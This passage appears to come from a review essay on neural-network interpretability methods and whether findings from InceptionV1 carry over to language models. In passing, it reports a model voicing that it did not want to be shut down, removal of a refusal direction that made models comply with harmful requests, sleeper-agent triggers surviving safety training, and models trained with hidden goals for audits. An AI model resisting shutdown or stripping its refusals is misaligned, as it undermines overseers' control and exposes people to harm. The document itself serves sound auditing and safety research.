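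Feature visualizations can also mislead. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built circuits into a network so that feature visualization showed arbitrary patterns while the network behaved normally on photographs. They found that ordinary networks process optimised images very differently from natural ones. They also proved that the technique is reliable only for an extremely small set of functions, which excludes black-box neural networks. Such a limit makes sense because two units can respond most strongly to the same image yet respond differently to every photograph. *Don't trust your eyes* recommends using the technique to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. The case for curve detectors still holds because the sorted photographs, the drawn curves and the weights all support it independently.

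On text, the program also has to handle discrete tokens. It can adjust the vectors that represent the tokens, but the activation often collapses when it replaces each vector with the nearest real token. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, had some success with a search that starts with blends of tokens and gradually narrows each blend to a single token. It produced short phrases that activated neurons more strongly than phrases found by searching a body of text. *What does BERT dream of?* reports that similar attempts failed on BERT, a larger model.

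Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, borrowed a better search from work on adversarial attacks. For a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens, their program maximises

$$f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i H(t_{i+1} \mid t_{\le i})$$

where $f(t)$ is the neuron's activation and $H$ measures how much each token surprises a language model, given the tokens before it. A large $\lambda$ favours readable prompts and a small one favours exciting ones. With 12 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{56}$ possible prompts, so the program uses gradients to shortlist 512 replacements for each position. It keeps eight prompts, one for each value of $\lambda$, tries 32 single-token changes to each, retains the best, and does this 300 times.

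One neuron in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model responded to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". It responded even more strongly to "i.e. for example", which a search through ordinary text would probably have missed because hardly anyone writes it. However, sixty runs of the method from different starting points reached peak activations from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run can miss the neuron's strongest trigger. Below an activation of about 5, the neuron also responded to many unrelated prompts. The method can now be applied to text, but nobody seems to have repeated the human studies with text prompts. The warning from Geirhos and colleagues applies at least as much to gibberish prompts as to strange pictures.

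Researchers who study language models mostly read passages that strongly activate a feature, and often have another model write the label. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) applies the older idea of optimization to the label itself, adjusting its words until they predict the feature's activations well. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that the sentences that most activate a neuron can suggest one meaning in one collection of text and a different meaning in another. Gorton applied this lesson to InceptionV1 by sampling photographs from ten levels of activation instead of only the top.

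### Saliency maps and their randomisation tests

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most affect the output. In the simplest version, the brightness of pixel $i$ is

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

where $S_c$ is the network's score for category $c$. Early maps persuaded people because the bright pixels tended to fall on the object.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, which destroys what the network has learned about the categories. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. A map that explains how the original network makes its decisions should change in both cases. Plain gradient maps did change,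 but guided backpropagation, which produces some of the sharpest maps, gave nearly the same picture after the researchers randomised the upper layers. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no training.

For text, the usual score of token $i$ is $e_i \cdot \partial S/\partial e_i$, where $e_i$ is the token's vector. This approximates how much the output $S$ would fall if the vector shrank to zero. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classifiers*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the randomisation tests on text classifiers and found that the conclusions from images did not carry over directly. They traced part of the problem to multiplying by the input. In an image of a handwritten digit on a black background, the pixels are zero everywhere except along the stroke, so multiplying the gradient by the input produces a map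 that shows the digit even when the weights are random.

Researchers apply these tests to language models, but the tests do not appear to be routinely required. Barez and colleagues still recommend saliency methods for debugging and for deciding what to examine more closely. They add that different methods can explain the same prediction in substantially different ways, and that some respond to input changes that do not affect the model.

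Gradients have become more useful inside the network. Suppose a component's activation is $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on another. Copying $a'$ into the first run changes the output score $S$ by roughly

$$\Delta S \approx (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial S}{\partial a}$$

Attribution patching is an approximation that estimates every component's effect at once, whereas activation patching needs a separate run for each. Researchers can check the estimates by running activation patching on the highest-scoring components and comparing the results.

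### Concept vectors, probes and steering

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) wanted people to be able to ask a network about concepts, such as stripes, instead of pixels. Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), starts from photographs of stripes and a set of random photographs. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations at one layer, and the vector $v$ perpendicular to its boundary becomes the direction for "striped". The score for the category "zebra" is then

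$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of zebra photographs with } \nabla h(f(x))\cdot v > 0}{\text{number of zebra photographs}}$$

where $f(x)$ is the layer's activations and $h$ is the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from them. A score of 0.9 means that adding a little stripiness would raise the zebra score for 90% of the photographs. Any two sets of photographs yield some vector, so the researchers repeated the procedure with many random sets and discarded concepts that scored no differently.

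"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution: Quantitative Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV)" applied TCAV to InceptionV1 and a successor, and also tested it on networks for which the more important concept was already known. These networks were trained on captioned photographs with different proportions of wrong captions, so some learned to rely on the caption and others on the picture. TCAV's scores reflected which one each network relied on. People who saw saliency maps of the same networks chose the more important concept only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

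A *probe* is the linear classifier alone, without the gradient step. Language researchers were already using probes around 2015 to look for grammar in activations, so the method did not simply come from vision. A probe can show that information is present in a model but not that the model uses it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave words arbitrary labels as a control. If a probe learns these labels nearly as well as it learns parts of speech, its accuracy reflects its own capacity to learn more than it reflects the model. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2021) removed a property from the activations and measured the damage to the model's predictions. A probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much the predictions depended on it.

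Work on vision networks helps explain why reading a concept and changing it call for different directions. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, start from a model in which activations are

$$x = \alpha s + \beta d$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the concept, $s$ is the direction that carries it, and $\beta d$ is unrelated variation. Take $s = (1, 0)$ and $d = (1, 1)$. The vector $w = (1, -1)$ reads the concept perfectly, because $w \cdot x = \alpha$ whatever $\beta$ is. But $w = 2s - d$, so pushing the activations along $w$ adds the concept and also removes something unrelated.

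To estimate the direction that carries the concept, Doumanoglou and colleagues use

$$\hat{s} = \frac{\text{cov}[x, z]}{\text{var}[z]}$$

where $z$ is the reading $w \cdot x$. If a yes-or-no label takes the place of $z$, this reduces to the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. Researchers who *steer* language models often use exactly this difference of averages. They compute it from two sets of prompts, then add a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model writes.

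The strongest evidence for steering comes from interventions on language models. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models. Removing this direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. However, steering often does worse than prompting. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of getting two Gemma models to produce a chosen concept in their output, and prompting beat every method that altered activations.

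Probes have had more practical success. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, called them "a really simple, really boring technique" that works. His team looked at jailbreak prompts that had gotten a model to help with something harmful. A probe on the model's activations could still detect that the requests were harmful, even for jailbreaks absent from the probe's training data. Nanda warned against reading too much into near-perfect scores, because few attackers have had a chance to try to defeat a probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), by a DeepMind team, reports that ordinary probes trained on short inputs failed on very long ones, and that new designs helped the team deploy probes in Gemini.

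Barez and colleagues describe a similar result for sleeper agents. Probes almost perfectly distinguished prompts with the hidden trigger from those without it, although safety training had failed to remove the triggered behaviour. Bad behaviour is therefore easier to detect than to remove, at least when researchers have deliberately trained it into the model.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model would differ if one training example had been missing. Koh and Liang (2017) brought this idea from statistics into machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. With $n$ training examples, removing example $z$ changes the error on a test input by about

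$$\Delta L_{\text{test}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\, g_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$$

Here $g_z$ and $g_{\text{test}}$ are the gradients of the two errors with respect to the model's weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error at the final weights. If both gradients point the same way, learning from $z$ also helped on the test input, so removing $z$ increases the test error.

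The direct way to check a training example's predicted influence is to delete the example, retrain the model and compare the actual change with the prediction. Koh and Liang's predictions matched almost exactly for a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits. For a small convolutional network, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86.

The influence-function formula assumes that the training loss is bowl-shaped and that training has reached its lowest point, but a deep network's loss has many low points, and training usually stops before reaching one. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi repeated the retraining test on image networks of various sizes. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks and often wrong for deeper ones, and their accuracy varied considerably between test images.

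Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) partly defended influence functions in *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* They found that the formula closely approximates what happens if training continues from the finished weights with less emphasis on a given example, and with penalties for straying far from the original weights and outputs. This is different from the effect of retraining, which is what a user needs to know to learn what a model would be like without certain data.

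Size is a further obstacle, because the table $H$ has one entry for every pair of weights, or about 46 trillion for InceptionV1 and $3 \times 10^{22}$ for GPT-3. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used a compact approximation of $H$ to reach models with up to 52 billion parameters. They examined one exchange in which a model said it didn't want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages mainly shared words with the exchange, while for the largest model they shared themes, such as survival and humanlike emotions in AI. The researchers checked their approximation against the quantity that Bae and colleagues identified, but didn't check it by retraining large models without the passages.

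Later tests have been discouraging. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions did poorly in most of its settings. The paper attributes this to errors in the approximation, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the fact that a change in the weights need not produce a matching change in behaviour. Google researchers scaled a related gradient method to an 8-billion-parameter model in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). It was better than a standard text search at finding passages that influenced an answer, but the text search was better at finding passages that stated the fact.

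According to Barez and colleagues, researchers increasingly combine this kind of data attribution with other methods. They study a model's internals to guess where a behaviour came from, then search the training data to confirm the guess. If the model learned the behaviour in a short round of fine-tuning, they could also run the original test by repeating the fine-tuning without the suspect examples, since a short round takes little enough compute to repeat.

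### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders went the other way, from language models to InceptionV1, though the idea behind them is older than both. In 1996 the neuroscientists Olshausen and Field showed that if a program has to rebuild small patches of photographs from as few parts as possible, the parts it learns resemble the edges that cells in the visual cortex respond to most strongly.

A sparse autoencoder does the same with activations. If $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction of the activation vector $x$, built from features with directions $d_i$ and strengths $f_i(x)$, training minimises

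$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises each active feature, which pushes the program to use few of them. This second penalty is multiplied by the length of $d_i$ because the program could otherwise reduce it by making the strengths $f_i$ tiny and the directions $d_i$ very long.

This formula doesn't measure meaning, and the description with the lowest loss may not match the network's own. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions of length 1 and always occur together at strength 1. Representing them separately adds a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single merged feature, pointing halfway between them, reconstructs the same vector with a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$. The autoencoder would merge them even if later layers used each for a different purpose.

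*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and extracted more than 4,000 features, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences. Human raters found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. Anthropic later turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model, which then brought up the bridge in answer to almost anything.

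Gorton trained autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, using activations from ten positions in each training photograph. Most positions show plain background and barely activate the network, so she sampled strong activations more often. The learned features included the known curve detectors and extra ones that fill the gaps between them. She confirmed their tuning with drawn curves like those Cammarata and colleagues had used. The method also separated features that were mixed together in single neurons. For example, it split a neuron that responds to object boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one.

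Another neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature. When Gorton raised the penalty $\lambda$, the double-curve feature faded and the single-curve features grew, which suggests that the double-curve feature was an error of the autoencoder. This change also shows that the list of features depends on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton calls the work a very early report based on examples. Her tests show what the new features respond to, but not that the rest of the network uses them.

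Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, moved on to the middle layers with a newer autoencoder design that drops the sparsity penalty and keeps the 32 strongest features for each input. This design helps reduce the number of features that never activate, which made up about 22 million of the 34 million in one of Anthropic's autoencoders. Bozoukov traced a path from features for left-facing and right-facing animals to a feature for animal faces in general, much like the mirrored dog pathways that Olah and colleagues had found in the neurons.

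Simpler methods often work better than sparse autoencoders on language models when researchers already know what they are looking for. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes built on autoencoder features with ordinary probes on 113 datasets, including ones with few examples or wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage for the autoencoders. In AxBench, autoencoders were also uncompetitive at detecting concepts and at steering. Nanda's team found that ordinary probes did better than autoencoders at spotting harmful requests with unfamiliar jailbreaks, and in 2025 it cut back its work on autoencoders.

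Autoencoders are more helpful when nobody knows what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and Nanda singles out how quickly one team found the goal with a sparse autoencoder. The three successful teams also had the training data, which the fourth lacked, so their success can't be attributed to the autoencoder alone. Still, a probe would have required the team to guess the goal first.

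Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied a version of Adebayo and colleagues' saliency-map test to sparse autoencoders. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, they trained autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. By common automatic measures, the features were about as interpretable as those from the trained models. A feature for a particular word can arise from the input alone, since even a random network gives different words different activations. An easily labelled feature is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned something. Showing that the feature matters requires an intervention, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

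Feature dictionaries also change when an autoencoder is retrained. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of a Llama model from different random starting points, and only about 30% of the features recurred. A researcher comparing features between InceptionV1 and a language model should first check how many recur when the autoencoder is retrained on the same network.

### Where the newest frontier tools came from

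Three tools now used on frontier models owe very different amounts to vision.

| Tool | What it takes from vision work | What it takes from work on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | Features and circuits as the units of explanation, gradient attribution, sparse coding | A way to treat a transformer as nearly linear by holding its attention patterns fixed |
| Jacobian lens | Gradient attribution and the study of networks as locally linear functions | The practice of translating activations into tokens with the model's own output layer |
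| Activation oracle | No documented source | Models that answer questions about activations in words |

An attribution graph shows which features were active on one prompt and how much each contributed to the others and to the answer. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in 2025, builds the graph from a "replacement model", in which a relative of the sparse autoencoder replaces the MLPs and learns to reproduce their outputs. The method then uses gradients to calculate the strengths of the connections. Attribution graphs descend directly from the InceptionV1 circuits, but those circuits hold for every image, while a graph covers a single prompt. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an account of why attention heads attend where they do, which has no counterpart in InceptionV1.

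The replacement model could compute an answer differently from the original, so researchers suppress a feature in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Even so, Anthropic reported that its graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

The Jacobian lens belongs to a family of methods that began in 2020 with the *logit lens*, which applies a language model's output layer to the activations of an earlier layer and lists the resulting tokens. One finding from these lenses, according to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), is that multilingual models pass through an English-like state before answering in another language. Early layers use different coordinates from the last one, however, so the logit lens often produces nonsense there. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*,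 published by Anthropic in 2026, corrects for this with a matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The derivative measures how a small change in the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at position $t$ would alter the last layer's activations at the same or a later position $t'$. Averaging the derivative over a thousand prompts gives the typical effect across contexts, and the output matrix $W_U$ converts that effect into token scores. A saliency map uses the same kind of derivative to explain one output for one image.

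Anthropic tested the lens by intervening on Claude Haiku 4.5. Training the model to write reflections on honesty lowered its dishonesty score on a separate test from 0.25 to 0.07, and the lens then showed more words such as "ethical" and "honestly" in its activations. Deleting the directions for those words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25, which is good evidence that the model uses what the lens found. On a second benchmark, deletion reversed only part of the gain. The lens can identify only concepts that fit in one token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the lens's averaging mixes predictions for many future positions and proposes a version that separates them.

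Some of the mathematics in this area comes from work on image models. *Equivalent linear mappings of large language models* (2025) rewrites a language model's whole computation on a given input as a single linear map, and cites earlier work that did the same for networks that remove noise from images.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trace their method to earlier language-model work and mention no vision research. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The training program scales each activation vector $v$ and adds it to the oracle's own activation $h$ at a placeholder token:

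$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The most similar method in vision is LLaVA, which also feeds vectors from another network into a language model, but neither method is known to derive from the other.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. One group of models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, the researchers taught models facts about invented people, then gave the oracle only activations from a sentence containing one person's name. Oracles for open models got about 14% of the facts right, up from 5% without training. The answers can't have come from the prompt, so the oracles extract some information from the activations.

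Activation oracles also often give wrong answers, and they were not trained to express doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that on many other tests an oracle could succeed by reconstructing the original text from the activations and using it to answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the activations contain from what the oracle can put into words, so a concept may be present even if the oracle doesn't mention it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a safety test in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. Oracles have not been used on image networks, so findings from InceptionV1 can't resolve these problems. The evidence has to come from more language models whose secrets the testers already know.

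## Choosing a small model and testing the result in a large one

Researchers who can't experiment on a frontier model, or can't afford to, have to study another network first. They have five main kinds to choose from.

| Candidate | What it makes easy | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier, such as InceptionV1 | Changing inputs smoothly, seeing what excites a unit, reading circuits from the weights | Text, attention, written answers, reinforcement learning |
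| Toy network | Checking a method against features that the researcher chose | Any assurance that real data have such features |
| Small language model | Retraining from several seeds, testing every component | Abilities and behaviours that only larger models have |
| Large open-weight model | Recording and changing activations in something close to the target | Cheap retraining, and the closed model's own data and training |
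| Language model trained to show a chosen behaviour | Scoring a method against a known answer | Evidence that the behaviour would look the same inside if it arose by itself |

Images are easy to look at and to vary smoothly, and impressive image models are fairly small. Stable Diffusion, which draws detailed pictures from written descriptions, is tiny by the standards of language models, so an image network simple enough to study is closer in size to one worth understanding. For some image tasks, researchers also know the exact correct output. A network that compresses and restores a picture should return the same picture, whereas nobody knows the right probability for every possible next word in a sentence.

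People also have names for relatively few patterns in images. In language models, researchers tend to look for concepts they already have words for, and they may dismiss whatever doesn't fit. When they study image models, they have to deal with useful features that have no name. This is a better argument for studying networks that generate or compress pictures than for studying InceptionV1, whose categories people named in advance.

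Nanda has nevertheless argued that, other things being equal, additional effort should go into language models. He wants to understand a frontier model of human-level ability well enough to help make it safe, and he expects language models to be a core part of such systems. But he also wants the field to keep studying a variety of models, because some insights carry over and guesses about which designs will matter are unreliable. The InceptionV1 results were among the main things that convinced him that a network could be reverse engineered at all.

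This argument about what the next researcher should work on is strongest for questions about language models themselves and weaker for questions about networks in general. For example, studying only one architecture can't show how much interpretability work would still apply to a new one. For a claim about a frontier language model, a small language model is usually the better place to start, but a close match in design and data doesn't guarantee that it is a reliable stand-in.

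### The same quirk, easy or hard to find

Researchers often score interpretability methods on language models with a planted behaviour ("model organisms" in the AI-safety sense), because they know what the method should find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether the score depends on how the behaviour was planted. They trained 61 models from OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, two open language models with about a billion parameters each. Each trained model had one of three harmless quirks: it treated eight false claims about baking cakes as true, favoured Italian food, or mentioned submarines whenever the subject was military.

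The researchers used seven training methods. In six, they trained a finished model further on conversations that showed the quirk, documents that described it, or pairs of answers in which the preferred answer showed it. They used each kind of data both with and without unrelated text mixed in. The seventh method, which they call integrated, added the quirk to the preference data that OLMo's developers had used to train the model. This is closer to how a real flaw might arise. The researchers also made 96 models by distillation, in which a clean model learned from the answers of a quirky one.

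A model that shows its quirk more often may be easier to diagnose. The researchers therefore adjusted the training until all versions of the model with a given quirk showed it about equally often when the relevant subject came up, nearly always within six percentage points of the integrated version. They then tried to uncover the quirks with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The oracle results depended a lot on how the model had been trained.

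| How the model got its quirk | Average rate at which activation oracles revealed it |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| Distillation from a directly trained model | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a model given extra preference training | 6.0% |
| Distillation from a model with integrated training | 4.8% |

Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for oracles and steering with essentially every quirk and both base models. Otherwise, no training method made quirks consistently easy or hard to find, and the rankings changed with the quirk, the interpretability method and sometimes the base model. Mixing in unrelated text should make a quirk harder to find, but it did so in only two of eight comparisons, made the quirk easier to find in two and had little effect in four. Changing only the source of the submarine data also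 changed the scores. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the pattern, though this was checked only for the cake quirk.

The choice of test models therefore affects how reassuring a clean result looks. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden quirk, and an activation oracle that never raises false alarms gives one answer that doesn't mention any. The chance falls to 13% if oracles reveal hidden quirks 41.1% of the time, but only to 18% if they reveal them 10.8% of the time.

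Szablewski and colleagues used small models and harmless quirks, so the figures for deception in a frontier model could be quite different. Their best results generally came from comparing the quirky model with a reference model, and someone auditing a frontier model often has no suitable reference.

The experiment included no vision classifiers, so it neither supports nor undermines any finding about InceptionV1. It also doesn't make InceptionV1 a better stand-in for a language model, because researchers can't use InceptionV1 to test whether a method would uncover a hidden preference for Italian food.

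In the experiment, a method's success varied widely between language models with the same design and similar behaviour. Success on one image classifier, trained once, is therefore weak evidence about a network with a different design, data and task. A method should at least have worked on several classifiers trained in different ways before anyone uses its score on InceptionV1 to predict its score elsewhere.

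### Do larger image networks have clearer units?

Anyone who applies results from a small network to a large one needs to know whether size itself makes networks easier or harder to interpret. There were reasons to hope larger networks would be easier. A larger network has more units, so it may have less need to store several features in each one. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, which might mean they rely on features people recognise.

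Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether scale makes image networks easier to interpret by comparing nine of them. The largest had 89 million parameters, about 13 times as many as the smallest, InceptionV1. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units and kept the 76,000 that passed their quality checks.

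When the example images were photographs, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of ten percentage points between networks would matter in practice, and they found no effect of size or training data that large. The newest designs did slightly worse than InceptionV1. The researchers also found that the 80% figure overstates how well people understand the units, because the two new photographs in the main test were among the strongest and weakest activators in the whole dataset. When they used photographs with slightly less extreme activations, accuracy fell sharply for both networks they tested.

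Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found another weakness in the test in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants' scores should have dropped to 50%, but they were 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a larger vision transformer, because participants could still rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating examples.

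The original scores for these networks were 83% and 80%. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, which reverses their order. However, ResNet-50 had less room to improve because its baseline was higher. Both gains are about 57% of the possible improvement. Neither correction gives the larger network an advantage close to ten points.

Colin and colleagues then designed a test without this shortcut and applied it to features from sparse autoencoders rather than to single units. Participants clicked on the part of a new image where they expected a feature to appear. On a scale where chance is 50, a small vision transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 80.3, and a version about four times as large scored 86. Four other models, more versatile and roughly as large as the second, scored between 71 and 79.7. So the larger model did better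 in the one comparison that mainly varied size, but differences in training mattered at least as much. The models' performance on other visual tasks didn't predict their scores.

Zimmermann and other researchers also automated the original test by having a program judge which images look alike. Among 835 image networks, InceptionV1 had the highest average score, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower. The program imitates the original test, so it may share that test's weakness. If the ranking is roughly right, though, InceptionV1 is unusually easy to interpret, and the share of its units that people can understand is probably too high an estimate for other networks.

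### Testing the claim on language models

The finding that larger models are no easier to interpret needs restating before anyone can test it on language models. One version is that the share of neurons people can explain rises by less than ten percentage points, if at all, as ordinary language models grow from one billion to 50 billion parameters. A fall in that share would also be consistent with the claim. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point rise from 35% to 45%, raters would have to judge about 370 randomly chosen neurons from each of two models.

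Starting with a small language model takes the least compute. It can show whether raters agree with one another and whether the test works on text at all, though a single model can't reveal a trend across model sizes. If the test fails on the small model, large size can't be the cause. Researchers can then repeat the test on larger open models, first within one family to keep other differences small, and then in a second family.

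*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) is a good example of such a design, although it began with the largest model. It examined the labels that language models write for sparse-autoencoder features in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, then repeated the main analysis on the 12-billion and one-billion versions. It also tested a Llama model with a differently trained autoencoder, and it varied the autoencoder's size and sparsity on the largest Gemma model to check that the results didn't depend on those settings.

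Each model in the series needs its own controls. One is to have raters also judge neurons from a copy of the model with random weights. In the automated image test, even an untrained network scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. Another is to shuffle the examples, so that raters judge a neuron from passages that excited a different one. Colin and colleagues used mid-ranked images for a similar purpose. If the score from uninformative examples changes with model size, uncorrected results can show a false trend or hide a real one.

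With models of several sizes, researchers can also fit a curve to the smaller ones and predict the result for a larger one before measuring it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) did this for language models with a built-in component that represents concepts people can read. Its curves predicted the error of an eight-billion-parameter model to within 0.11 nats, a standard unit of prediction error. For the interpretability scores, the only success it reported was that the forecasts stayed within the scores' natural ranges, which is a much easier test. The scores did improve with more computing power, so models designed to be interpretable may be an exception to the claim about ordinary models.

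Researchers also have to decide whether to follow a count or a share. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) counts the neurons that match across independently trained models, in both vision and language, and describes their number with a power law:

$$|\mathcal{R}| = c\,x^{\alpha}$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of matching neurons, $x$ is model size, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the data. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, a model 100 times larger would have ten times as many matching neurons. If it had 20 times as many neurons in total, the share that match would be half as large. Someone trying to explain a whole model would care about the share, while someone looking for a few familiar neurons might care only about the count.

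### What the language-model evidence shows

Nobody seems to have run this whole sequence for the claim about size, but two studies cover parts of it. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested how interpretable neurons were in language models of five sizes, the largest with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. Raters spent a minute or two reading passages that strongly activated a neuron. They called it interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

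About 35% of the neurons in ordinary models passed, with no clear trend, and 33% passed in the largest model. This agrees with the finding from image networks. But the raters saw only 60 neurons from each model, so each percentage is uncertain by about 12 points either way, and a ten-point rise could easily have gone unnoticed. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about the measure, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when it fires strongly and several others when it fires weakly.

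The study was mainly about a new design that discourages neurons from sharing features. In models with up to 40 layers, the design raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share reached only 42%. Someone who had tested only the models with up to 40 layers would have forecast about 60% for the 64-layer model, which is roughly four times larger than the 40-layer one.

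The researchers don't know why the benefit shrank. They suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise. They had also seen neurons split as models grew. For example, a small model had one neuron for hexadecimal numbers, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters.

The second study, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), replaced the human raters with language models. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. A model given only the explanation then predicted the neuron's activations on other text, and the score was usually the correlation between predicted and real activations. Most explanations scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that scores fell steeply as the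 model under study got larger. OpenAI suggested that later layers may be harder to explain.

Lower scores in larger models could mean that their neurons are less interpretable, or that the automated method works poorly on them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in automated interpretability scores to choices in the scoring procedure. Comparisons across model sizes therefore have to use the same procedure. Researchers should also check some explanations by replacing a neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measuring how much the model's output changes. OpenAI described this check but mostly relied on the correlation between predicted and actual activations, which takes less compute.

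The claim that size alone doesn't make units easier to interpret has held up so far in ordinary language models, but the evidence is limited. There were too few human ratings to rule out a moderate improvement, and the automated scores suggest that units are harder to interpret in larger models, which makes it doubtful that size has no effect at all. These results are of little use for judging the latest frontier models, because the largest model with human ratings had about 50 billion parameters, a small fraction of Kimi K2's total. They also concern single neurons, whereas researchers now often work with features from sparse autoencoders.

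The language-model ratings came out a year before the image study. A reader in 2023 who cared only about language models would have learned more from those ratings than from extrapolating the image results, even though the image study had a better procedure. It used more participants, a threshold chosen in advance and a harder version of the task, all of which would improve a new test on text.

### When nobody outside the company can open the target

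Outsiders can't make the final measurement on a closed model, but they can report that a result held in open models of certain sizes and families, and forecast that it will hold in the closed one. They should be less confident in the forecast the larger the closed model is than the largest model tested, since a fourfold increase in size was enough to disrupt the pattern in *Softmax Linear Units*. They should also be less confident if the result depends on how the developer trained the model, because outsiders seldom know the training details and *The Model Organism Lottery* shows how much those can matter.

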